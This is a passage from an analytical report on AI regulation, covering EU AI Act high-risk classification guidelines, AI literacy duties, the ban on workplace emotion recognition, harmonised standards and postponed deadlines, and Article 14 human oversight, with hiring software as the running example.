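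California narrowed its definition during drafting as well. An earlier version also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision, a standard close to the one the Center for Democracy & Technology had wanted in New York. The agency removed that wording in 2025 after businesses objected.

The state approved the final regulations in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part, so as of early December 2026 no employer has had to prove that its reviewers meet the test. A written policy with weights in it will not be enough to prove this. The regulations require a reviewer to "analyze" the output but set no minimum time per case. Because of the same gap, Uber and its drivers argued over what two employees in Kraków had actually done.

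## Guidelines and official FAQs on the EU AI Act

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* to explain which systems count as "high-risk" under the AI Act. In New York and California, an employer can take a hiring tool outside the rules by changing how its staff use the output. If the draft's reading prevails, employers won't be able to do this under the AI Act.

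The Act had set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI. According to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Commission wanted more time to work in comments, and its delay helped speed up the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission had already consulted on the subject in June and July 2025. It first asked for comments on the draft by 23 June 2026, then moved the date to 23 July. No final version had appeared by early December.

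### Two routes into the high-risk category

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product regulated by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical example. The second covers particular uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in eight areas that include hiring, education, policing and the courts. A use that is not on the list does not count under this route unless the Commission adds it through a delegated act, a measure that lets it amend parts of a law.

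In June, Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the draft interpreted the conformity assessment test broadly and would catch more products than businesses had assumed. In July, the European Union narrowed the test itself. A product no longer meets it if it needs outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. A connected toy that needs a certificate solely because of weak parental controls would presumably stay out of the high-risk category.

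Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider classifies its own system before selling it, and national authorities can check the result.

General chatbots are harder to classify, because their makers may never mention recruitment or credit. In the draft, the European Commission treats such a system as high-risk if the maker presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, particularly feasible and foreseeable ones. A clause in the terms of service that forbids ranking job applicants does not keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category if the maker's advertising shows a recruiter using it for that purpose.

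*Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported complaints from business groups that the draft left legal uncertainty and could cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI. They have a point about chatbots. The Act ties intended purpose to what the provider specifies, and the Commission itself excludes foreseeable misuse, so it is hard to see how a provider that never mentions recruitment has specified it as a purpose. The Commission has a stronger case when a provider advertises a use that its fine print forbids, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes promotional material.

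Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone, including a customer, can become subject to a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel department that sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs might therefore have the same duties as a vendor of ranking software. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a system whose use is on the list if the system does one of four limited things, an exception lawyers call the filter. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The table pairs each condition with examples from the draft.

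| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership against an official register | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the official who decides |
| It improves the result of a finished human activity | Flagging contradictions in completed work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| It detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence them without proper human review | Checking past hiring for bias, using anonymised data | Doing so while also evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
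| It prepares for an assessment | Showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

The recruiters' example fails because a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even when it meets one of the conditions for an exemption. Profiling has the same meaning as in the GDPR.

Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies. They must write down their reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. A national authority that disagrees can order the provider to meet the high-risk rules, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

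### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a vendor sells software that compares CVs with a job description, scores each applicant and shows recruiters a "top 5". Recruiters can override the ranking. The Commission uses almost the same example, and its reasoning on the points that matter runs as follows:

1. The use is on the list, which includes AI intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates.
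2. The recruiters' power to override the ranking does not help the vendor. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", according to the Commission, because it cannot change what the system is for. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also be the way out of the category.
3. None of the four conditions fits. Scoring an applicant is a judgement, so it is neither procedural nor preparatory, and nobody has finished an assessment that the software could improve or check.

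The Commission does not discuss profiling in this example, but the profiling rule would make the filter unavailable anyway, because the software predicts how well a particular person would do a job.

A low weighting could take the New York bookkeeping firm outside the city's law, but it would make little difference in the EU. The Commission considers it enough that a system "appreciably influences" the decision, for instance by scoring applicants, and the vendor has to classify the software before it knows how much weight any customer will give the output. Vendors may point out that the rankings in the Commission's example are "a primary input for decision-making", which is much more than appreciable influence. It would help if the Commission specified in the final guidelines which standard applies.

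Providers can't avoid the high-risk rules just by selling software in pieces. For example, one module might copy data out of CVs, a second compare the data with the job description, and a third send interview invitations. The first could be exempt on its own, but if the modules together materially influence who gets the job, the Commission assesses them as one system. It applies the same principle to AI agents, programs that carry out chains of actions, whenever their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision on an individual case.

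What the vendor can do is change the product. The draft contains several pairs of tools that look alike and get different answers:

- Software that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search is exempt. Software that searches the CVs itself and returns a shortlist is high-risk, although New York's FAQ leaves searches of a CV bank outside the city's law.
- Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt. If it works out the required qualifications itself, it is high-risk.
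- A tool that a jobseeker uses privately to rank vacancies is outside the list altogether. A tool that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk.

These distinctions seem sensible, but the drafting is careless in places. The Commission exempts the CV database as a "narrow procedural" task and then cites the provision on preparatory tasks. Either condition would exempt the database, but a vendor has to document which one it relies on.

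### "A sufficient level of AI literacy"

Vendors of hiring software have had a draft more than eighteen months before the rules bind them. The AI literacy duty, by contrast, took effect before guidance on it was available. From 2 February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. It applied to practically every organisation that used AI, and the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025) observed that the Act contained little detail on what compliance would look like.

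Cabral (2025) doubted that the AI literacy duty in Article 4 could apply so widely. The Act defines AI literacy in terms of people's rights and obligations under the Act, but many everyday systems fall into none of its regulated categories and so create no rights or obligations. Cabral argued that Article 4 therefore cannot cover those systems, because there would be no rights or obligations for people to understand.

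The European Commission addressed the duty in *AI Literacy*, an official FAQ that National Law Review dates to 7 May 2025, three months after the duty took effect. The Commission said the duty covers a company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text, and that those staff should learn about specific risks such as hallucination, when a model presents false information as fact. The Commission did not discuss Cabral's argument, but that argument is hard to reconcile with its answer.

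The AI Office promised not to impose strict requirements. At a minimum, though, an organisation should:

- give its people a general understanding of AI and of the systems it uses;
- consider whether it develops AI systems or only uses other companies' systems;
- consider the risks of those systems and what staff need to know about them;
- fit its measures to what staff already know, the setting, and the people the systems affect.

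The Commission also said that companies did not need a certificate, an AI officer, a governance board or a test of employees' knowledge. An internal record of training was enough. Companies often had to do more than ask staff to read a system's instructions. For a small translation agency whose staff used a chatbot, a short session on the chatbot's typical errors and a note of who attended would probably have been enough.

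Under the FAQ, companies had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge but did not have to measure it. It is hard to see how a company could be sure of the level without measuring it somehow. In practice, the Commission had turned a duty to reach a result into a duty to make a reasonable effort.

In July 2026 the European Union put much the same idea into the law. The new Article 4 requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The amendment removed the phrase "sufficient level" and took effect six days before national authorities could start to enforce the article, so no authority could penalise a breach of the old wording while that wording was in force.

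A programme that met the FAQ's minimum should easily count as a measure to support AI literacy under the new wording. Companies that bought elaborate courses or certificates did more than either text required. The new wording is also vague, because the article does not specify how much support is enough. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states coordinate, must adopt recommendations. The FAQ had already pointed companies to a collection of examples, but included a warning that copying them brought no presumption of compliance.

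### When reading emotions becomes illegal

A mistake about literacy training is less serious than a mistake about the Act's banned practices, which no safeguard can make lawful. One banned practice is using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools. Emotion recognition is generally high-risk but legal elsewhere, or when its purpose is medical or safety-related. Whether a system is banned can therefore depend on what counts as a "workplace".

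The Commission defined "workplace" in its guidelines on prohibited practices of February 2025, the month in which the ban on emotion recognition at work began to apply. Its later draft guidelines on high-risk systems quote the definition: "any specific physical or virtual space" where people do tasks assigned by an employer or by an organisation they are affiliated to, which includes some self-employed people. A delivery platform that used its app to look for frustration in freelance couriers' faces would probably be breaking the law, even though the couriers have no office or employment contract. If a shop used the same software on its customers, the software would be classed as high-risk instead of banned.

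The draft guidelines on high-risk systems also treat inferring someone's emotions from their face, posture or way of typing as a use of biometric data, but not inferring an article's tone from its words. Software that analyses the wording of employees' messages should therefore fall outside the biometric part of the high-risk list, although it may still be high-risk under the employment part, which covers monitoring workers' behaviour.

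By the time enforcement began, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported, companies had relied on the definition of "workplace" for eighteen months. The literacy FAQ included the question of whether authorities could penalise breaches dating back to February 2025. The Commission did not answer it, replying only that the prohibitions applied from then and that cooperation between authorities would ensure coherence.

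### How far non-binding guidance binds

The Commission says its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, like its other guidelines, are not binding. The examples in the draft are not exhaustive, and a system's inclusion among them does not make its use lawful.

Law firms nevertheless advise clients to act on the draft. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect the draft to influence regulators and suggest that companies review how they classify their AI uses. Lewis Silkin (2026) stresses that the text is neither final nor binding, but calls it the most detailed material on high-risk classification that the Commission has published. Osborne Clarke tells businesses to develop governance arrangements and warns that the filter may be narrower than many providers expect. Because firms that sell compliance advice have a reason to make guidance sound important, their advice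 is better evidence of what companies will do than of what the law requires.

National authorities matter more, because they will enforce most of these rules and did not write the guidance. Early signs suggest they will adopt it. AESIA's *Article 4*, a page from Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces most of the Commission's literacy FAQ almost word for word. IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, passes on the high-risk draft in the Commission's words. Republishing the guidance does not test it in a case, but an authority that has published the Commission's answers as its own information would find it awkward to fine a company for following them.

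The Act also gives some guidelines limited legal effect. Member states must take guidelines that the Commission issues under Article 96 into account when they set and apply their rules on penalties. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems are based on Article 6(5) instead, so it is less clear that this obligation covers them.

The pressure to follow the high-risk guidelines comes mainly from the paperwork. A vendor that claims an exemption must state in writing which condition it meets and why its system does not profile anyone, and must give this assessment to authorities on request, so any departure from the Commission's examples will be on record. The vendor's name will also be in the EU database, which the Commission encourages customers to check before they buy, and a cautious customer could reject an exemption even if no authority has questioned it.

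Companies have more to lose by wrongly claiming an exemption, which risks a fine and a forced redesign, than by treating a product as high-risk unnecessarily, which wastes money. If the Commission has interpreted the high-risk category too broadly, as business groups say, few vendors will want to challenge it in court. Its position on general chatbots could then govern the market for years without a court reviewing it.

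The draft does not cover what a high-risk provider must do. The Commission has left that to further guidelines and the overdue technical standards.

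## Harmonised standards for the EU AI Act and the postponed deadline

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out most of what a maker of high-risk AI must do, often in vague terms. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", accuracy must reach an "appropriate" level, and people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to turn these terms into requirements that companies can follow and inspectors can check. The two standards bodies missed the first deadline, and the EU then postponed the rules themselves.

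### Two requests

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* dates the Commission's formal request for standards to 22 May 2023. Parliament and the governments were still negotiating the Act, so the committee started work on standards for a law whose wording could change. Its deadline was April 2025.

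The request covered ten areas. Eight concern the AI system itself: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are quality management within the company and conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules.

In February 2025 about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. The April deadline passed without a finished standard. In June the Commission replaced its request with one based on the adopted Act and set a new deadline of August 2026, the same month the high-risk rules were due to apply. Even standards finished on time would have come too late for the Commission to review and cite them before the rules applied.

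In a presentation to national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), JTC 21 gave its reasons for the delay. It said the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and that building consensus took time. The subject had also attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard before.

### Who sits on JTC 21

National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts, who come from more than 20 countries. Four EU-funded organisations represent interests that might otherwise be missing. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The consumer body ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. Seven Commission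 officials are registered as observers and advise on the law, but they do not vote or draft.

The share of committee members who work for industry is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, according to *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites the committee's own survey from spring 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

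The survey is weaker evidence than the Commission suggests. Of 195 eligible people, 146 responded, and they may not be representative, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). If most of the 49 who did not respond work for companies, the majority could disappear. An independent consultant might also count as corporate in one tally but not the other.

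Outsiders cannot easily find out the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants who pass on information from meetings to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission told campaigners that it held no documents listing the experts' affiliations.

A headcount of participants would not show who has influence. The Commission argues that industry will inevitably play a central role because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also acknowledges that the four funded organisations struggle with the cost of taking part and the length of the process.

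### The October 2025 shortcut

By autumn 2025 the second deadline was in doubt too. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October and adopted what they called an exceptional package, intended to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes.

Under the first measure, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments". National bodies normally vote on a draft twice, once during the public enquiry and again after the committee has revised the text. Under the second measure, a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the second vote and go straight to publication, and the committee would deal with the comments in the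 next version of the standard.

Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, so the smallest group of drafters would be finishing the texts that most directly affect people's rights.

CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that every draft would still go back to its working group, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. They said they had to balance speed against inclusiveness and consensus.

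This is a fair answer on the drafting group, since somebody has to finish a late text, but it is less convincing on the vote. The standard could be published with a real flaw that a consumer group had found during the enquiry, and companies could build to that version until the committee replaced it. The Commission could still restrict the faulty clause or refuse to cite the standard, but it would then be correcting mistakes that the committee used to correct.

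### EN 18286, the first standard to be cited

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, incident reporting and monitoring after sale.

The Commission had already considered an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for this purpose and rejected it because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards generally define risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. A firm could manage risks to its own objectives well while its software turned away qualified applicants. CEN and CENELEC nevertheless put ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry as a European standard, without any plan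 to have it cited under the Act. A vendor could therefore be certified to a European standard on AI management without gaining a presumption of conformity with the Act.

The enquiry on EN 18286 opened in October 2025 and closed at the end of January 2026. The draft failed on both the number of national bodies in favour and the share of the population they represent, and it drew 1,288 comments. The committee's editor prepared responses, and experts met in London from 2 to 6 March to debate those still contested. Because the draft failed the enquiry, it cannot skip the second vote. If it had narrowly passed and skipped that vote, the comments could have waited for the next edition.

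CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, about fifteen months after the first deadline but before the second. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which had helped write the standard, welcomed it as a stronger safeguard for consumers against unsafe or unfair AI.

The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274 and announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The citation came almost three years and five months after the original request. Digital Policy Alert's entry on the decision mentions no restriction, but providers should check the notice in the Official Journal, because the Commission put its reservations about the excavator and cybersecurity standards there.

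A vendor of CV-ranking software that follows the standard gains the presumption of conformity only for its quality management. The standard also deals with human oversight and data quality, but by requiring procedures for them. A vendor with excellent procedures could still sell a ranking that is inaccurate or hard to override.

Lawyers may argue about whether the presumption covers Article 17. The Commission's 2025 request describes it as covering "Articles 9 to 15", which set requirements for the system, whereas Article 17 places a duty on the company. The Commission evidently believes the presumption covers Article 17, because it tested ISO/IEC 42001 against that article for this purpose, and the 2026 amending regulation refers more broadly to "requirements or obligations". The question would matter only if an authority challenged a company that had followed the standard.

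Small firms may need EN 18286 less than large ones because the July 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management duty in a simplified way. Only microenterprises had that option before.

### The remaining drafts

The other standards were well behind. ETUC's newsletter gives their position in February 2026:

| Draft | Subject | Articles | Position in February 2026 |
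|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | With the Commission for comments before the enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | With the Commission for comments before the enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | About to go to the Commission |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Still in drafting, with a target of 15 June for the step before the enquiry |
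| prEN 18284 | Datasets | 10 | The same |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12 | In enquiry until 10 February |

The newsletter gives no milestone for the drafts on cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

The Commission cited EN 18286 just under a year after its enquiry opened. If the enquiries on bias and datasets opened in the summer of 2026 and the drafts moved at the same speed, the Commission would cite them in the summer of 2027, a few months before the rules for hiring software apply. A failed enquiry on a harder subject could easily use up those months, and the shortcut could save time only for a draft that passes its enquiry.

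The Commission's early comments give it more influence over these drafts than its formal observer role suggests. The committee sends each text to the Commission before the national bodies see it in the enquiry, and the Commission will later decide whether to cite the text. A drafting group with little time therefore has good reason to accept the changes officials request.

### How the dates moved

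On 13 November 2025 CMS saw no firm sign that the EU would broadly delay the Act. Six days later the Commission proposed such a delay. Under its proposal, the start of the high-risk rules depended on whether companies had enough support, in the form of standards, guidelines or common specifications (technical rules written by the Commission itself). The rules for listed uses such as hiring would have applied six months after the Commission decided that there was enough support, and those for AI in regulated products twelve months after. Without that decision, the rules would have applied on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

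Parliament and the Council removed the condition and kept the last possible dates. This delayed the deadline by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in products. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July.

According to the preamble to the amending regulation, the European Union postponed the deadline because standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and member states were late in setting up their authorities. Keeping the original date would have risked a "significant increase in implementation costs".

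The case for delay was strong in August 2026. The Commission had not cited any AI standards, and many countries did not have a working authority. Without a delay, companies would have had to interpret every open term themselves, and perhaps redesign their products when the standards came out. Unlike large vendors, a start-up may not be able to afford to do that work twice.

The delay leaves people who are subject to these systems, such as a job applicant rejected by hiring software in early 2027, without the protection that the Act promised from August 2026. Some of the loss is permanent, because the Act exempts unchanged systems that are already on the market, and the amendment makes this exemption easier to use. A vendor that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements. The postponement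 therefore gave vendors 16 more months to bring to market products that may never have to comply.

The postponement also sets an awkward precedent, because the standards bodies were late and legislators moved the deadline in response. There is no evidence that anyone on JTC 21 delayed on purpose. But under the Commission's first plan, the date the Act began to bind companies would have depended partly on the pace of a committee that includes many of them. Parliament and the Council were right to remove that link.

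If the standards are late again, the fixed dates will leave companies in the same position in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. According to the preamble, the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place in time, for legal certainty and to avoid further delays, but there is no sanction if it fails to. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications, although it could issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient.

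The amendment removes machinery from the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are machinery standards on AI, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards. For example, the maker of an excavator with an AI camera system that detects people nearby could use JTC 21's work on accuracy to support a presumption of conformity with machinery law.

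### Can a standards committee decide what is fair?

Product standards traditionally deal with physical safety. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. The risk management draft covers both and includes methods for judging whether a provider has reached an "acceptable level of risk", including risk to rights. Engineers have long experience of deciding how much load a hook should bear, but no comparable expertise in deciding how much discrimination is acceptable.

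Accuracy shows the difficulty. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job, that 200 of them are suitable, and that a vendor can set its screening software in two ways:

| Setting | Suitable applicants rejected | Unsuitable applicants passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 90% |
| Lenient | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 90% |

Both settings make 100 mistakes, so their accuracy is the same, but the strict one saves recruiters time and rejects 40 more suitable applicants. If a standard required 90% accuracy, each vendor would choose between the settings, whereas if it limited wrongful rejections, the standard's writers would make that choice for every vendor.

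The overall figure can also hide differences in error rates between groups. Suppose 20 of the suitable applicants have employment gaps because of illness, and the lenient setting rejects 12 of them but only 8 of the other 180 suitable applicants. The software then wrongly rejects 60% of the first group and about 4% of the second, still with 90% accuracy. Someone has to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference is too large.

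Robustness raises the same problem. The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies. A standard can specify an exact test, such as submitting the same 1,000 CVs in two layouts and counting how many results change. But whether it is tolerable for 2% or 10% of results to change depends on how much a wrong result harms the applicant, which testers can't determine from the software alone.

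The Commission's own criteria for reviewing standards conflict here. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. Setting any number for "appropriate" accuracy interprets the law, while omitting one leaves the choice to the provider. A provider could then set a lenient threshold, document it properly, and still claim the presumption of conformity. Excavator makers, by contrast, had a test object of a fixed height, which critics could argue was too tall.

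Corporate Europe Observatory took the dispute to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that cited standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice held in the case about Irish building stone, and that the rule of law should therefore govern how committees write them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make the committee more balanced. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), ANEC and the consumer federation BEUC had asked for wider reform, including principles and limits for harmonised standards in the EU's standardisation law.

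The Commission answered that a draft is not part of EU law until it is cited, so the Court's 2024 ruling on public access to standards does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that it would have to refuse access to such papers because disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The distinction has a basis in the case law, but in practice it means the public gains a right to read a standard only after the committee has made the choices in it. The exception is the enquiry, when the public can see a finished draft but not who argued for what.

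The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She also suggested ways for the Commission to press those bodies to be more transparent. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether a private committee should be making these choices.

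As an alternative, the Act lets the Commission write common specifications on accuracy or bias. Officials answerable to the public would then set the thresholds, and companies would get the same presumption of conformity. The Commission prefers standards because they reflect a consensus of industry and society, and it would probably need many of the same experts to write its own specifications. A sensible division would leave the test methods to JTC 21 and have the Commission set the thresholds, at least where they determine how often software may wrongly turn people away.

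Member states and the European Parliament can still object to a standard after it has been cited. The objection to the excavator standard followed fatal accidents that a petitioner could point to. Rejected applicants, however, rarely find out that software misjudged them, so a lenient accuracy standard could remain in use for a long time before anyone had the evidence to challenge it.

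## How human oversight is being defined under the EU AI Act

Hiring software that misjudges an applicant does less harm if the recruiter notices the mistake. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires makers of high-risk systems to give recruiters and other users a realistic chance of noticing such mistakes. The requirement will apply to makers of hiring software from 2 December 2027. A high-risk system stays high-risk no matter who checks its output, so the open question is how good the checking has to be.

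### Five abilities

The duty to provide for human oversight falls first on the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026). Oversight must prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider must also allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a vendor of CV software can't assume that every recruiter will open the CVs behind a ranking.

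Human oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A provider can build them into the product where that is "technically feasible", specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to do five things. The table puts the open terms in quotation marks and applies them to software that scores job applicants.

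| Ability | Open terms | What is unsettled for CV software |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | "properly understand", "duly monitor" | Whether recruiters must know the error rate for applicants with career gaps, or only that errors happen |
| Stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | "remain aware" | Whether a warning on the screen is enough |
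| Interpret the output | "correctly interpret" | Whether recruiters must know why someone scored 62, or only what a score of 62 means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | "in any particular situation" | Whether recruiters are free to override if they must justify each case to a manager |
| Intervene, or stop the system | "safe state" | What happens to applicants whose cases are half finished |

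Providers have to enable the five oversight abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which is another open term. A provider could argue that a system with modest risks needs only a limited version of each ability.

The wording on automation bias is the weakest of the five. People must be able to "remain aware" of the bias, but the Act does not require them to overcome it. In *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the German engineering association VDE, which also sells AI consulting, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure. That is a much stricter duty than the Act's. A customer who relied on VDE's summary might expect software that keeps recruiters from trusting it too much, while the vendor might think a training video was enough.

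Spain's AI supervisory agency developed a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025), with companies in a regulatory test programme. The guide covers the abilities one at a time. For understanding and interpretation, it refers providers to transparency measures. One such measure is to show people what would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested for credit scores. For example, if software refuses a family state aid, the family should learn under what conditions it would have qualified.

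According to AESIA, the level of oversight depends mainly on a person's powers to override and stop the system. It distinguishes "human in the loop", where a person approves each action before it happens, from "human on the loop", where the system acts on its own and a person can reverse the result afterwards. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends prior approval, even when there are many actions to approve, because damage to someone's rights may be hard to undo.

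### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 sets a numerical requirement for oversight only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The value of requiring two reviewers depends on the word "separately". Suppose that each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm the same false match 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate is still 20%. If both see a high confidence score before they look at the faces, the rate would probably fall somewhere in between, because the score would bias both toward confirming. Uber required two employees to agree before it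 closed a driver's account, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal still found the reviews of three drivers largely symbolic.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it "disproportionate", another vague term. In these areas, a false match can cost someone their liberty. If many countries use the exception, the rule will mostly protect people in places such as stadiums and shops.

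### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Europe's data protection authorities had already asked for competence and authority in WP251, their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. The AI Act adds training and support but doesn't define either.

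"Support" may turn out to be the most important of the four words, because it could include time. Even a recruiter with a statistics degree and full authority cannot oversee much with twenty seconds per applicant. But an employer could also argue that a help desk counts as support.

Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

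Sources disagree on whether a deployer must carry out the oversight measures that the provider specified. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that it need not, because the duty to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and the duty to monitor requires only passive observation. But AESIA tells deployers that they must implement the measures, and VDE lists this among their tasks.

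The text favours the reading by AESIA and VDE, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions "pursuant to" a paragraph about "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". But that paragraph mentions the measures only while protecting the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so a court could accept either reading. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, a provider could meet its duty by writing a good oversight plan that no deployer has to follow.

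Many deployers may not reach that question. According to an IAPP article, teams asked who oversees their systems tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

### How oversight got its own draft standard

Companies are waiting for the European standards committee JTC 21 to turn these open terms into specifications they can build to. The committee first covered human oversight in a broader draft. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a record kept by Serbia's standards institute, describes a Part 1 that also covered logging and transparency. VDE still expected that combination in February 2026.

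The committee then split up the draft within a few months. On 11 March 2026 it had a new project for a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). By late May, Part 3 covered only human oversight, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. Part 1, by then reduced to logging, went out for public comment on 28 May, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Logging reached the national standards bodies about ten weeks before oversight did.

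DIN published the oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. If the draft moves as fast as the quality management standard did, the Commission could cite it about four months before the rules apply to hiring software.

The draft's scope and contents list are free. DIN sells the English version from €105.20, although BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* invited people in Britain to read the draft online and comment on it. The draft contains both requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, and is not specific to any sector.

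### What the contents list shows

DIN's public contents list shows which questions the committee took up, but not how it answered them. The table matches headings from the list with words in the Act. Both the matches and the questions in the last column are inferences from the wording.

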